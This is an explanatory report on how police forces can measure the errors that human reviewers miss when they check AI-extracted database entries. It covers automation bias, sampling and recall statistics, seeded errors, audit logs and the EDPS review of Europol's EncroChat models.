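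A reviewer who does not have the source can judge an item only by whether it seems plausible. The Copilot error that contributed to West Midlands Police's decision on the Maccabi Tel Aviv fans was an invented match between Maccabi and West Ham. Both are real clubs, so the fixture looks plausible. The chief constable later wrote, in a letter quoted by Calder and colleagues, that the force had believed the item came from a Google search. A reviewer who does not know that an AI tool produced an item may not think to check whether it was made up. Calder and colleagues also warn that a language model may choose "he" or "she" in a statement based on a person's job, and that the reviewer might not notice.

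### Ability and readiness to reject

One reviewer may catch more errors than another by being better at telling wrong entries from right ones, or simply by rejecting more entries, whether right or wrong. Psychologists study this kind of decision using signal detection theory, which separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each entry gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Spurious entries look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct entries look odd. The reviewer rejects everything that looks worse than a certain cutoff. Two numbers describe the reviewer:

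- Ability to tell the groups apart: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)
- Position of the cutoff: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at distinguishing wrong entries from right ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject entries.

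The reviewer in the running example has a catch rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 1%. Since z(75%) is 0.67 and z(1%) is −2.33, d′ is 3.0 and c is 0.83. If a supervisor tells the reviewer to reject when in doubt, the instruction moves the cutoff but does not make the reviewer any better at reading reports, so d′ stays at 3.0.

| Instruction | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Spurious entries left, of 4,000 | Correct entries lost, of 46,000 |
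|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only when sure | 50% | 0.13% | 2,000 | About 60 |
| Usual practice | 75% | 1% | 1,000 | 460 |
| Reject if in doubt | 90% | 4.3% | 400 | About 1,970 |

Under the stricter instruction, reviewers remove 600 more spurious entries but also about 1,500 more correct ones. That may be worthwhile for entries that name a suspect, especially if a second person checks the rejections. It makes less sense for victims' phone numbers, because officers may need them. A force could raise its catch rate from 75% to 90% just by emailing reviewers the stricter instruction, and if it reports only that rate, the loss of correct entries won't show.

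Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures, presumably to save effort, but also fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics.

People's attitudes to AI had a similar effect. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more wrong figures, rejected more correct ones and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a tendency to reject figures improved accuracy. In a list where 92% of the entries are correct, the same tendency could make a reviewer less accurate, so the experiment is not a good reason to staff a review team with sceptics.

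### Checking face-recognition candidates

The evidence closest to policing comes from staff who check the output of face-recognition software. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a task from the Australian Passport Office, where software searches for existing passports that show the applicant's face under another name. Participants saw an applicant's photo and the eight most similar faces from a database of over a million. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched. Half of the lists contained a match.

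The 24 passport staff who did such checks at work were right 48.1% of the time, and the 48 untrained students and members of the public were right 47.6% of the time. Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1%.

The researchers also calculated each group's cutoff for declaring a match and found no significant differences, so the specialists were better at telling faces apart, not just more cautious. They picked the wrong person less often, but when the right person was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that nobody matched.

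Years in the job made no difference to the scores of either group of staff. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reported similar results from an earlier test. Passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos when the person was standing in front of them, and they did no better than students or the general public on the other tasks. These results support Green's doubts about whether people can do the checking that policies assign to them.

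Checking text should be easier than matching faces in some ways. A face can change in the years between two photos, whereas a phone number in a report either matches the entry or does not. Reviewers of text can also usually read the surrounding sentences, and they need not be limited to 18 seconds. The task is more like face matching when an extractor links a mention to a known person. A program that searches a large database for "Danny" will return the people whose records best match the mention, and the wrong candidates become more convincing as the database grows. The face software likewise returned lookalikes, which White and colleagues think is one reason their task was so hard.

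### When errors are rare

Matches were also unrealistically common in the passport test, as its designers acknowledge. Half of the lists contained a match, but by some estimates only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The designers cite laboratory work in which people checking photo ID became worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and suggest that people could perform substantially worse in real checks than in the test.

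A reviewer who has just accepted fifty correct entries expects the next one to be correct too, and so looks less closely or needs stronger evidence before rejecting it. In signal detection theory, needing stronger evidence is called a shift in the decision criterion. This shift is partly reasonable, because when almost every entry is right, a vague doubt is usually mistaken.

Suppose the force buys a better extractor, which still outputs 50,000 entries but only 500 spurious ones instead of 4,000. At 20 seconds an entry, a reviewer who used to meet about 14 errors an hour now meets about two. Assume that the catch rate falls from 75% to 50% as a result:

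- Old extractor: 4,000 × 25% = 1,000 spurious entries left, and 3,000 removed
- New extractor: 500 × 50% = 250 spurious entries left, and 250 removed

The database has a quarter as many spurious entries as before because the extraction software improved. Without any review, the new extractor would leave 500 spurious entries, half as many as the old one left after review. The reviewer now finds 250 errors instead of 3,000, and each takes over an hour of reviewing to find instead of less than six minutes.

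The review might do more harm than good on some types of entry. If the false rejection rate stays at 1%, the reviewer deletes 495 correct entries to remove 250 spurious ones. If the catch rate is lower entirely because the reviewer is more reluctant to reject entries, with d′ still at 3.0, the reviewer deletes only about 67 correct entries. A force can't tell which is happening from the number of rejections alone.

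Beck and colleagues tested for this effect over a short sequence. Some participants saw three correct figures at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how they handled the next seven. Three may be too few to create an expectation, though. With the new extractor, a reviewer would see about a hundred entries for each wrong one.

The experiments on automation bias also contained many more errors than a good extractor makes. Of the suggestions counted in the results, 30% were wrong in the radiology study and 57% in Beck and colleagues' study. These frequent errors reminded participants that the AI could be wrong, so they may have caught a larger share of errors than a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred would.

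### Long sessions and short deadlines

Comparing an eleven-digit phone number with the police record takes sustained attention. When attention fades, a reviewer can still check whether the number looks like a phone number, but this quicker check almost always leads to accepting it. Fatigue is therefore likely to lower the catch rate more than it raises the false rejection rate.

Research on passport checks fits this account. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports error rates of up to 20%, even with good photos taken in the same light. Over a single long session, people become considerably worse at spotting pairs that show two different people, and time pressure has a similar effect. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people with less time to decide anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion.

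Their own experiment was too short to measure fatigue. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, which could mean they were losing interest or had learned the task. Across participants, the raw correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors, the researchers found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

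A police reviewer who spends 20 seconds per entry checks 180 an hour and more than a thousand in a working day. No study described here followed anyone checking text for that long, so it is unknown how long a session should be. A force can at least avoid giving the longest and most ambiguous reports to reviewers at the end of a shift.

### Which remedies have worked

**Training** has mixed results. The passport staff, who had limited training, did no better than students, and White and colleagues note that some recommended methods of comparing faces have failed in tests. The specialist examiners did much better, but they may have been more talented to begin with. In the radiology study, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

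*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger benefit in a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee doctors at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower in the group with more training (odds ratio 0.09). With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers want it confirmed in a larger group.

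Feedback looks more promising than general instruction. White and colleagues cite studies in which people became better at matching faces after learning which of their decisions were right. Police reviewers rarely get this information, because a wrong entry they accept may not be discovered for years.

Since individuals differ so much, choosing the right people may help as much as training them. White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by how well they perform on a test that imitates the job. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* applied this idea, using two sets of 80 application photos to work out which passport staff should do the checking. A police force could test its analysts in the same way on its own reports, and the longest-serving analysts may not score highest.

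**Rewards** made no difference in an experiment by Beck and colleagues, who offered half of their participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. This may be because the bonus was small and most people could expect not to win it, or because participants were already trying their best. The experiment did not test the pressure of being accountable to a supervisor. If reviewers have to answer only for wrong entries that they accept, they will probably apply a stricter cutoff and reject more correct entries.

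The AI Act's approach is to warn people, by requiring providers to help them stay aware of automation bias. In Beck and colleagues' study, some participants saw three wrong figures at the start, which should have been a more vivid warning than a sentence on a screen. They did no better afterwards than participants who started with three correct figures.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing people why an AI reached its conclusion does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong output. An extractor that explains, "Mr Lis is a suspect because the report places him at the scene", gives the reviewer a reason to agree. Highlighting the source passage instead gives the reviewer something to check the entry against.

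**Displayed confidence scores** are largely untested here, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who saw a score with reviewers who did not. A score could make reviewers check doubtful entries more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to check the rest less carefully, and high-scoring entries can be wrong. The model that confused the sender of an invoice with the recipient reported 95% confidence. Until a force has tested the display on its own reviewers, it is safer to use scores to choose which entries a person reviews, without showing the scores on screen.

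**Deciding before seeing the output** addresses the cause of anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgement, so the labels could draw attention to omissions without influencing that judgement. This order was a precaution, and the results do not show how much anchoring it prevented.

It also takes a police force a lot of staff time, because someone has to read every report in full. A quicker version hides only the role. The reviewer would see "Tomasz Lis" beside the full report, choose victim, witness, suspect or unclear, and only then see what the extractor chose. At an assumed minute each, the 2,000 entries that name a suspect would take about 33 hours. A force could try this on half of those entries and use ordinary list review for the other half, to see whether hiding the role catches more wrong roles.

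## Measuring what the review misses

A wrong entry that a reviewer has accepted looks the same in the database as a correct one, so a police force has to search for the errors its review misses. It can plant known errors in the review queue, recheck some accepted entries, read some reports in full, and compare what two independent reviewers find.

Much of the evidence on such checks comes from civil litigation. Lawyers have to hand over the documents the other side has asked for, often from collections of millions, and researchers have studied how many they miss. Judging whether a document is relevant is usually harder than judging whether a phone number matches a report, so lawyers' error rates are a poor guide to those of police reviewers, but the sampling problems are much the same.

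### Planting known errors

The force first mixes seeded errors, which are entries known to be wrong, with the real entries in its reviewers' queues. It should tell reviewers that seeds exist, but not which entries they are. If reviewers reject or correct 150 of 200 seeds, their catch rate is 75%.

Another 200 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how much difference chance could make. If the force repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. For a share *p* of *n* items, a common approximation is:

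Interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the interval for the catch rate runs from about 69% to 81%, so reviewers would miss between 760 and 1,240 of the 4,000 spurious entries in the running example. Rates for particular types of error are less certain. If only 50 of the seeds have a wrong role and reviewers catch 20 of those, the catch rate for roles is 40%, but the interval runs from about 26% to 54%.

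Seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones inflate the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of misread digits and 31% of rule errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did. Suppose also that the extractor makes equal numbers of the two, but nine in ten of the force's seeds are misread digits because those are easy to write. Reviewers would then catch about 77% of the seeds but only 57% of the real errors. The force would expect about 920 spurious entries in its database, when the actual number would be about 1,740.

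A seed can also stand out by its format. It might lack a confidence score or have a differently spaced phone number, and reviewers would soon learn to recognise such signs. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether language models can find errors inserted into scientific papers, had to avoid artefacts that would make the errors trivial to spot. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses.

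The most realistic seeded errors are the extractor's own mistakes on the reference set, which the force can show to reviewers with the reports they came from. These will not include mistakes that the annotators also overlooked, so the measured catch rate will probably still be a little too high.

Too many seeds can also distort the result. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a blog post from the health-technology company Qure.ai, describes hiding three audio recordings with known answers in every batch of 30. If a police force planted errors at the same rate, one entry in ten, the share of wrong entries in the queue would rise from 8% to about 17%, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. Planting 200 errors among 50,000 entries would raise the share to only 8.4%.

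A seed that reaches the live database is a false record that the force created itself. The force should add seeds only to the review queue and keep the list of them hidden from reviewers. The program that loads accepted entries should check each one against the list and block any seed. Staff should then account for every seed before the batch loads. In the example, reviewers caught 150 seeds and the program blocked 50, which accounts for all 200. If the total is only 199, the batch should wait until someone finds the missing seed. The review software must also keep seeds out of searches and alerts that run before approval.

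Seeds about real people need the most care. An entry that names Mr Lis as a suspect would be a realistic test, but a leak could get him arrested. Invented reports about invented people are safer for testing roles, though convincing ones take time to write. If a seed replaces a real entry in the queue, the force must send the correct version to another reviewer afterwards, or it will lose a witness's details.

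### Rechecking accepted entries

The force directly estimates how many wrong entries are in the database by drawing a random sample of accepted entries and having someone compare each with the original report, image or recording.

In the running example, list review accepts 46,540 entries, of which 1,000 are spurious. A sample of 300 would contain about six of these. Six errors in 300 is 2%, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 340 to 2,000 spurious entries. This interval comes from an exact calculation because the simple formula is unreliable with so few errors.

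If the checker finds no errors, the simple formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out errors in the unchecked entries. Under the rule of thumb from software testing, the upper limit is 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of entries checked. The true error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or some 465 of the 46,540 accepted entries. To be fairly sure that the rate is under 0.1%, the force would need to check 3,000 entries and find no errors, which would take about 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

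The checker should not know what the first reviewer decided. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare litigation reviewers who know the earlier decision with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the error this causes. A police force can hide the first decision by mixing accepted and rejected entries and removing the verdicts. Checking rejected entries also reveals correct ones that the force should have kept. Reviewers in the example reject 3,460 entries, 460 of them correct, so a sample of 300 rejections would include about 40 correct entries.

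Hiding the verdict from a checker does not remove the checker's incentive to find few errors. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (2024), Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe a lawsuit over a failed Irish insurance company, in which experienced barristers reviewed documents from a collection of over 300 million. They found that the elusion test, a common check in litigation that counts the relevant documents in a sample of those the review left behind, was highly unreliable. The people doing the check know that finding fewer relevant documents makes the review look more complete, so they apply stricter criteria for relevance, consciously or not. A sergeant who checks his own unit's entries is in a similar position, so the checker should come from outside the unit.

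Choosing when to stop can bias the result too. According to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a confidence interval is biased if the same sample determined when the review ended. The same thing happens if a force tests 300 entries a week and publishes the first result that shows no errors. With a true error rate of 1%, each week's sample has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but the chance of getting at least one such sample in twelve weeks is about 45%. The force should decide on the sample in advance and publish whatever it finds.

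Checkers also make mistakes, and the best evidence comes from a 2009 exercise run by the US standards agency NIST. Law students and contract lawyers marked 49,285 documents as relevant or not relevant to mock legal requests. The participating teams appealed 2,976 of these decisions, and a senior lawyer for each request overturned 89% of those. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, re-examined a sample of the overturned decisions to see whether they were matters of opinion. They found that the senior lawyer was clearly right in almost nine out of ten and judged only about 5% to be arguable, though they had expected many borderline cases.

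The senior lawyers also made mistakes. Grossman, who had been one of them, rejudged ten of her own contested rulings without seeing her earlier answers and confirmed only five. Cormack had picked these ten as doubtful or wrong, so her usual error rate was probably far lower. Both researchers had also taken part in the original exercise, so they were not independent judges of it. Still, the results are a good reason to have a third person reread the source whenever a police checker and the first reviewer disagree.

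Software that reports on the quality of a review may leave out reviewers' mistakes. Relativity's *Review validation*, part of the manual for a litigation document system, warns that its validation "does not check for human error" and recommends separate checks.

### Reading whole reports for missed items

To find details that are absent from the database, people have to read a random sample of whole reports without seeing the entries. Suppose they read 400 reports and find 2,000 details, 178 of which are not in the database:

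Recall = (2,000 − 178) ÷ 2,000 = 91.1%

About 160 of the absent details would be ones the extractor missed, and the other 18 would be correct entries a reviewer deleted.

Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. In an example from Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article, a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of the ones the software found. Overall recall is therefore 42% (70% × 80% × 75%), though a supplier might advertise only the 80%. If poor scanning made 5% of the details in police reports unreadable, recall in the running example would fall from 91.1% to about 86.5%. The sample would show this loss only if its readers used the original pages.

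The simple formula gives an interval of 89.9% to 92.3% for the 91.1%, but it treats the 2,000 details as independent tests. Details in the same report tend to succeed or fail together. A blurred page can make a victim's name, address and phone number unreadable, and an officer's unusual shorthand can cause extraction errors throughout a report. A fifth detail from one bad page therefore adds less information than a detail from another report.

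Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of details per report, and ρ measures how alike the results within one report are. It ranges from 0, when there is no similarity, to 1, when the software always finds either all of a report's details or none of them. With five details per report and ρ at 0.25, the design effect is 2. The 2,000 details are then equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, and the interval widens to 89.3–92.9%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 400, and the interval would be 88.3–93.9%.

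The formula assumes that reports contain similar numbers of details, which is rarely true. The bootstrap is a practical alternative. A program repeatedly draws 400 reports from the sample, allowing repeats, calculates recall each time and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. It must draw whole reports, because drawing single details would treat those from the same report as independent.

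Reading 400 reports at six minutes each takes 40 hours, so a force may be tempted to use a smaller sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, shows that a small sample can make recall look much higher than it is. In his example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not return, so its recall is 25%. A sample of 100 unreturned documents will contain three relevant ones on average, but about one sample in twenty will contain none, giving an estimated recall of 100%. The average estimate is also too high, at 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to take small samples.

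Larger samples can mislead too. Grossman and Cormack criticise litigation suppliers who sample 385 documents to get a margin of error of five percentage points, then apply that margin to recall. The margin holds for a share of all 385 documents, but recall is estimated from only the relevant ones. A sample of 385 reports like Rochester's would contain about 23 phone numbers. If two were missing from the database, estimated recall for phone numbers would be 91%, with a confidence interval of roughly 72% to 99%.

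A quicker way to look for missed items is to check the documents in which the software found nothing. Relativity's *Detector QC* recommends checking these separately from documents in which the software detected personal information. It suggests building a queue for each type of detail, such as all documents with no detected social security number. A police force could do the same for reports with no detected phone number, and would probably find some numbers written out in words. But the queue leaves out reports where the extractor found one number and missed another, so it can't replace the random sample.

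### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The fourth step uses two people who review the same entries independently. In a batch of 1,250 entries, suppose reviewer A finds 90 errors and reviewer B finds 80, with 72 in common. B found 72 of A's 90, or 80%. If B finds 80% of all errors, B's 80 imply a total of 100:

Estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ errors in common = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

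Together the reviewers found 98 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Suppose the batch contains another 50 misread digits that neither reviewer can detect because both are working from the scanner's text instead of the original page. The reviewers would still find 90 and 80 errors with 72 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 150, so 52 errors would remain instead of two.

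The estimate can also be too low when reviewers work separately, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 misread digits and 100 wrong roles, and each reviewer catches 82 of the first and 31 of the second, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Each reviewer finds 113 errors. By chance, they would both find about 77 of the same errors, which gives an estimated total of 166 instead of 200. Separate estimates for digits and roles give the correct total of 100 for each, so the force should estimate each type of error separately.

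Wrong rejections, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer also rejects ten correct entries, with no overlap between them, the calculation becomes 100 × 90 ÷ 72 = 125. A third person should remove these mistakes before the estimate is calculated. It is then sensible to treat the result as a minimum.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers who work together come to share misunderstandings. In the Irish lawsuit, pairs of barristers received the same briefings, and Harbison and colleagues report that they often agreed more with each other than with the lawyers who checked their work. On one group of requests, two barristers agreed on 74% of the documents they had both reviewed, but agreed with the checking lawyers on only 72% and 69%. The differences are small, and on another group the pattern reversed. Because a small team can't discover a shared mistake by comparing its own answers,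 Qure.ai turned to recordings with known answers. Seeds can help a police force find shared mistakes in the same way, provided they include the kinds of error both reviewers are likely to miss.

### Sampling by risk group

If 2,000 of the 46,540 accepted entries name a suspect, a random sample of 300 will include only about 13 of them. The force should therefore sample each risk group separately, such as suspects, victims and everyone else, and take a larger share of entries from the groups where an error would do the most harm.

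Suppose it checks 300 suspect entries and finds 18 errors, then checks 300 of the others and finds six. As with the reference set, it has to weight each result by the size of its group:

- Suspects: 6% of 2,000 = 120 wrong entries
- Others: 2% of 44,540 = about 890 wrong entries
- Overall: about 1,010 of 46,540, or 2.2%

Without the weighting, the overall rate would come out at 4%, nearly twice as high.

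Webber notes that sampling groups separately can also make the overall estimate more precise when their error rates differ, and that it helps to take more of the sample from groups with rates nearer 50%. A force may still prefer to check more suspects for the sake of the people involved, even if this improves the overall estimate less.

### Correcting the results on UK incident logs

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, applied this kind of sampling to British police text. Their software classifies incident logs by signs of vulnerability and does not extract names, phone numbers or other identifiers. Its error rates therefore do not apply to an extractor, but the same method can be used to measure an extractor's errors.

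The researchers obtained 2,977 logs that control-room staff and officers had typed as events unfolded, covering three months in one area of a UK police force. The force first removed every word that was not on an approved list, about 7% of the text. The researchers then split the longer logs, producing 3,850 segments of up to 400 words. They ran a small language model, trained for the task on American police reports, five times on each segment to detect evidence of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They combined the five results into one label: no evidence, uncertain or strong evidence.

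One person then reviewed 250 segments. The researchers chose the segments by label because a simple random sample would have consisted mostly of segments with no evidence. They took 40 in which the model had never found evidence of any indicator, about 25 per indicator in which it had found strong evidence in at least four of the five runs, and the rest from the uncertain group. They chose at random within each group and added more segments where the first counts were too low. The reviewer checked every segment for all four indicators and marked each label as correct, too weak, too strong or based on irrelevant text.

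| Indicator | "No evidence" labels the reviewer agreed with | "Uncertain" labels agreed with | "Strong evidence" labels agreed with | Logs with any evidence, before correction | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) |
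| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3–10.3%) |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1–4.0%) |

The model's "no evidence" labels were reliable, but most of its uncertain labels were wrong. It had labelled hotel stays as homelessness, hospital visits as mental illness and drinking as drug use. Most corrections removed or weakened a label. Corrections for mental ill health were more mixed, and the share of logs with strong evidence of it rose from 12.1% to 17.1% after correction.

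To extend these findings to all the logs, Relins and Birks used a bootstrap. A program drew 250 segments from the reviewed ones, allowing repeats, and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each type of label. It then randomly relabelled all 3,850 segments at those rates. For example, if the reviewer had changed 86% of uncertain homelessness labels to no evidence, the program would change about 86% of all such labels. It then gave each log the strongest label of any of its segments and counted the results. After 10,000 rounds, the researchers took the median result as their estimate and the middle 95% of results as the interval. Because the program calculated separate rates for each label, the extra uncertain segments in the sample did not distort the totals.

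The accuracy of the correction depends on a single reviewer. Relins and Birks acknowledge that they had no second reviewer to compare with, but argue that the largest corrections were of obvious mistakes that any competent person would catch. This argument is convincing for a hotel stay labelled as homelessness, but less so for judgements about how strong the evidence was. The reviewer also saw the model's label while checking it, which may have led to too few corrections. The published intervals account for chance in which segments were sampled, but not for the reviewer's own errors.

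The published intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty about missed cases. The reviewer found no overlooked homelessness in 171 segments, so all 10,000 rounds assumed that the model never overlooks it. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the model could have overlooked homelessness in up to about 1.8% of such segments. Applying that rate roughly to the 2,687 logs labelled as having no evidence of homelessness would add as many as 47 logs to an estimate of 87 and raise the share to about 4.5%, above the top of the published interval.

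The researchers could not rely on the force's own records for the correct answers. Control-room staff had flagged 358 logs for mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of these and strong evidence in 220 logs that had no flag. The researchers read some of the logs and found that many of the flagged ones were prank calls or traffic incidents, while unflagged ones explicitly named mental health conditions. A police force that tests its review against existing database fields may have the same problem.

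Relins and Birks consider their corrected totals defensible but advise against trusting the label on any single log. Likewise, a force may know that about 1,000 of the 46,540 extracted entries it accepted are wrong without knowing which ones.

### Override and agreement rates

The override rate, which is the share of entries that reviewers reject or change, does not measure accuracy, though forces may prefer it because their systems already record it. In the running example, reviewers reject 3,460 of 50,000 entries, an override rate of 6.9%. Someone who rejected 3,460 entries at random would have the same rate but remove only about 277 of the 4,000 spurious entries. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since the extractor may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention.

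Agreement between reviewers is also a poor substitute for measuring their errors. In their 2012 article, Grossman and Cormack asked eleven people, mostly lawyers and judges, to say which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Two participants said that none were, so they agreed completely, but each was right about only 64% of the letters. The most accurate participant was right about 96%.

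*Document categorization in legal electronic discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared automated systems with a review by 225 lawyers and concluded that the software was no less accurate than human reviewers. Three reviews of the documents agreed with one another on only 70% to 76% of them. Without an independent answer key, such low agreement can't show whether the original lawyers, the later reviewers or the software made the mistakes.

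Comparing reviewers' decisions can still reveal a problem. In the Irish lawsuit, one barrister was still marking 97% of his documents as relevant when the other three in his group had fallen to 15% or less. Harbison and colleagues attributed this to a broader idea of relevance that he had developed as he worked. A police force that sees a gap like this should have someone reread the reports. Agreement is only weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors, because two reviewers who accept all 50,000 entries will agree on every one and catch no errors.

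## Auditing the review, and what audits of police systems have found

A force can find out how many mistakes its reviewers miss by seeding errors and rechecking samples, but people outside the force also need a way to test its claims. Police bodies often say that a person checks every result. An auditor can test this only with records made during the review, because no reviewer will remember one phone number among thousands, and a written procedure describes only what reviewers were supposed to do. The main case so far is Europol, whose supervisor has examined its machine learning since 2021 and has found records missing several times.

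### What an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor visits the force in the running example, where the extractor produced 50,000 entries. The first test is whether the log holds the same number of decisions. If it holds only 49,200, the auditor can search the database for the other 800 entries. If any are there, they were added without a review, so the claim that a person checked every result is false.

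This test requires the extractor's original output. If the system overwrites entries that reviewers correct and deletes entries they reject, the auditor can't compare the reviewers' decisions with that output. The table lists what the force should keep. The first seven items belong in the log for each entry, and the last describes the review as a whole.

| Record | What it reveals | What nobody can test without it |
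|---|---|---|
| Original output and software version | Every entry the software proposed, including those later rejected | Whether the review covered everything, and how many errors it removed |
| What the reviewer saw | The source passage, highlights and any earlier verdict on the screen | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| Order of the entries | What came first in the queue or the list of candidates | Whether reviewers favour the top candidate or miss more late in a shift |
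| Scores and thresholds | How sure the software was, and which entries skipped review | Whether the force followed its own threshold, and whether high scores sway reviewers |
| Time spent | How long each entry was open | Whether reviewers approved entries faster than they could read them |
| Decision and reviewer | Who accepted, corrected or rejected the entry | Whether one reviewer accounts for most of the errors |
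| Later changes | Who altered the entry afterwards, and when | Whether the review caught an error or somebody else did |
| Measured catch rate | The share of known errors that reviewers reject | Whether the review works |

An average review time can hide decisions made too quickly. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,260 decisions in a seven-hour shift, an average of 20 seconds each, as the force planned. The log might show that 900 of them took three seconds each and the other 360 about a minute each. Three seconds is too short to find a name in a report and check the person's role, so the reviewer probably approved most of the entries without opening the source. A long time is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the entry on the screen during a phone call.

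When an error gets through, the auditor needs a record of what was on the reviewer's screen. If "Tomasz Lis, suspect" wrongly passed review, the reviewer may have seen the whole burglary report or only the sentence containing his name. In the first case the force may need to retrain the reviewer, and in the second it needs to change the screen. The log can store the version of the report, the passage that the software highlighted and the display settings instead of a picture of every screen, provided the force can still reproduce the view.

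The database needs to record who made each change after the review, and when. Six months after the review, a detective might discover that Mr Lis is a witness and correct the entry. If the database keeps only the latest version, an auditor who compares it with the extractor's output will credit the reviewer with the detective's correction.

Even a complete log cannot show whether a reviewer was paying attention, because someone can open a report, wait 20 seconds and click "accept" without reading it. The auditor therefore also needs the catch rate and the seeded errors it was calculated from, to recalculate the rate and check whether most of the errors were easy to spot.

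A drawback of keeping all this is that the log contains personal data about the people in the reports and a minute-by-minute record of how employees work. Staff who expect a reprimand for slow decisions may rush, which would make the review worse. A force can reduce this risk by giving only auditors access to the log and by telling reviewers what the times are for.

### Europol's claim of "faultless" output

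In late 2020 Europol planned to use machine learning on messages that police had obtained by hacking EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that criminals used. According to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, there were more than 60 million messages, and Europol wanted to run seven models over them once so that analysts would have fewer to check. One person spending five seconds on each message would need more than 80,000 hours to read them all.

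Europol had to consult the EDPS before it could use the models, and the EDPS responded with its *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol*, signed in March 2021. The planned uses included deciding which messages analysts should look at first and extracting entities, which the extractors described here also do. The risks the EDPS listed included misidentifying people and attributing behaviour to the wrong person.

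To address these risks, Europol said its experts would validate every result by comparing it with the source information, and that this would ensure the system's output was "faultless". None of the experiments described earlier found reviewers who caught every error, and checking results cannot reveal messages that the models failed to select.

The EDPS considered that Europol had adequately described how far people would be involved, and wrote that their involvement "appears to be meaningful". It based this judgement on Europol's descriptions of the planned review, not on measurements of it. The EDPS also asked Europol to clarify at what stage the human check takes place, and whether and how reviewers' findings would help retrain the models.

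Europol could truthfully say that a person had validated an extracted name whether an analyst checked it before it entered the database or only when writing a report. The earlier check keeps a rejected name out of the database, but by the time an analyst writes a report, the name may already have been there for months, where colleagues can find it and other software can compare it with new data.

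The EDPS concluded that it could not assess whether the planned processing as a whole complied with the Europol Regulation. Europol's formal notification did not describe the processing, and the information it supplied separately was not detailed enough. For example, it did not explain what would happen if the models learned from incorrect data. The EDPS also questioned a reported accuracy of 99.8% for a face-comparison model. The figure came from a public set of photos, and Europol had not shown that it held for people of different ages and ethnic origins.

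The EDPS was most concerned about errors that go unnoticed, because one wrong result can lead to further wrong inferences, which can multiply quickly. It therefore asked Europol to mark data that came from the models, and data that staff had inferred with the models' help, so that people could trace an error through the databases and correct it. Auditors could then use the same marks to check that the error had been corrected.

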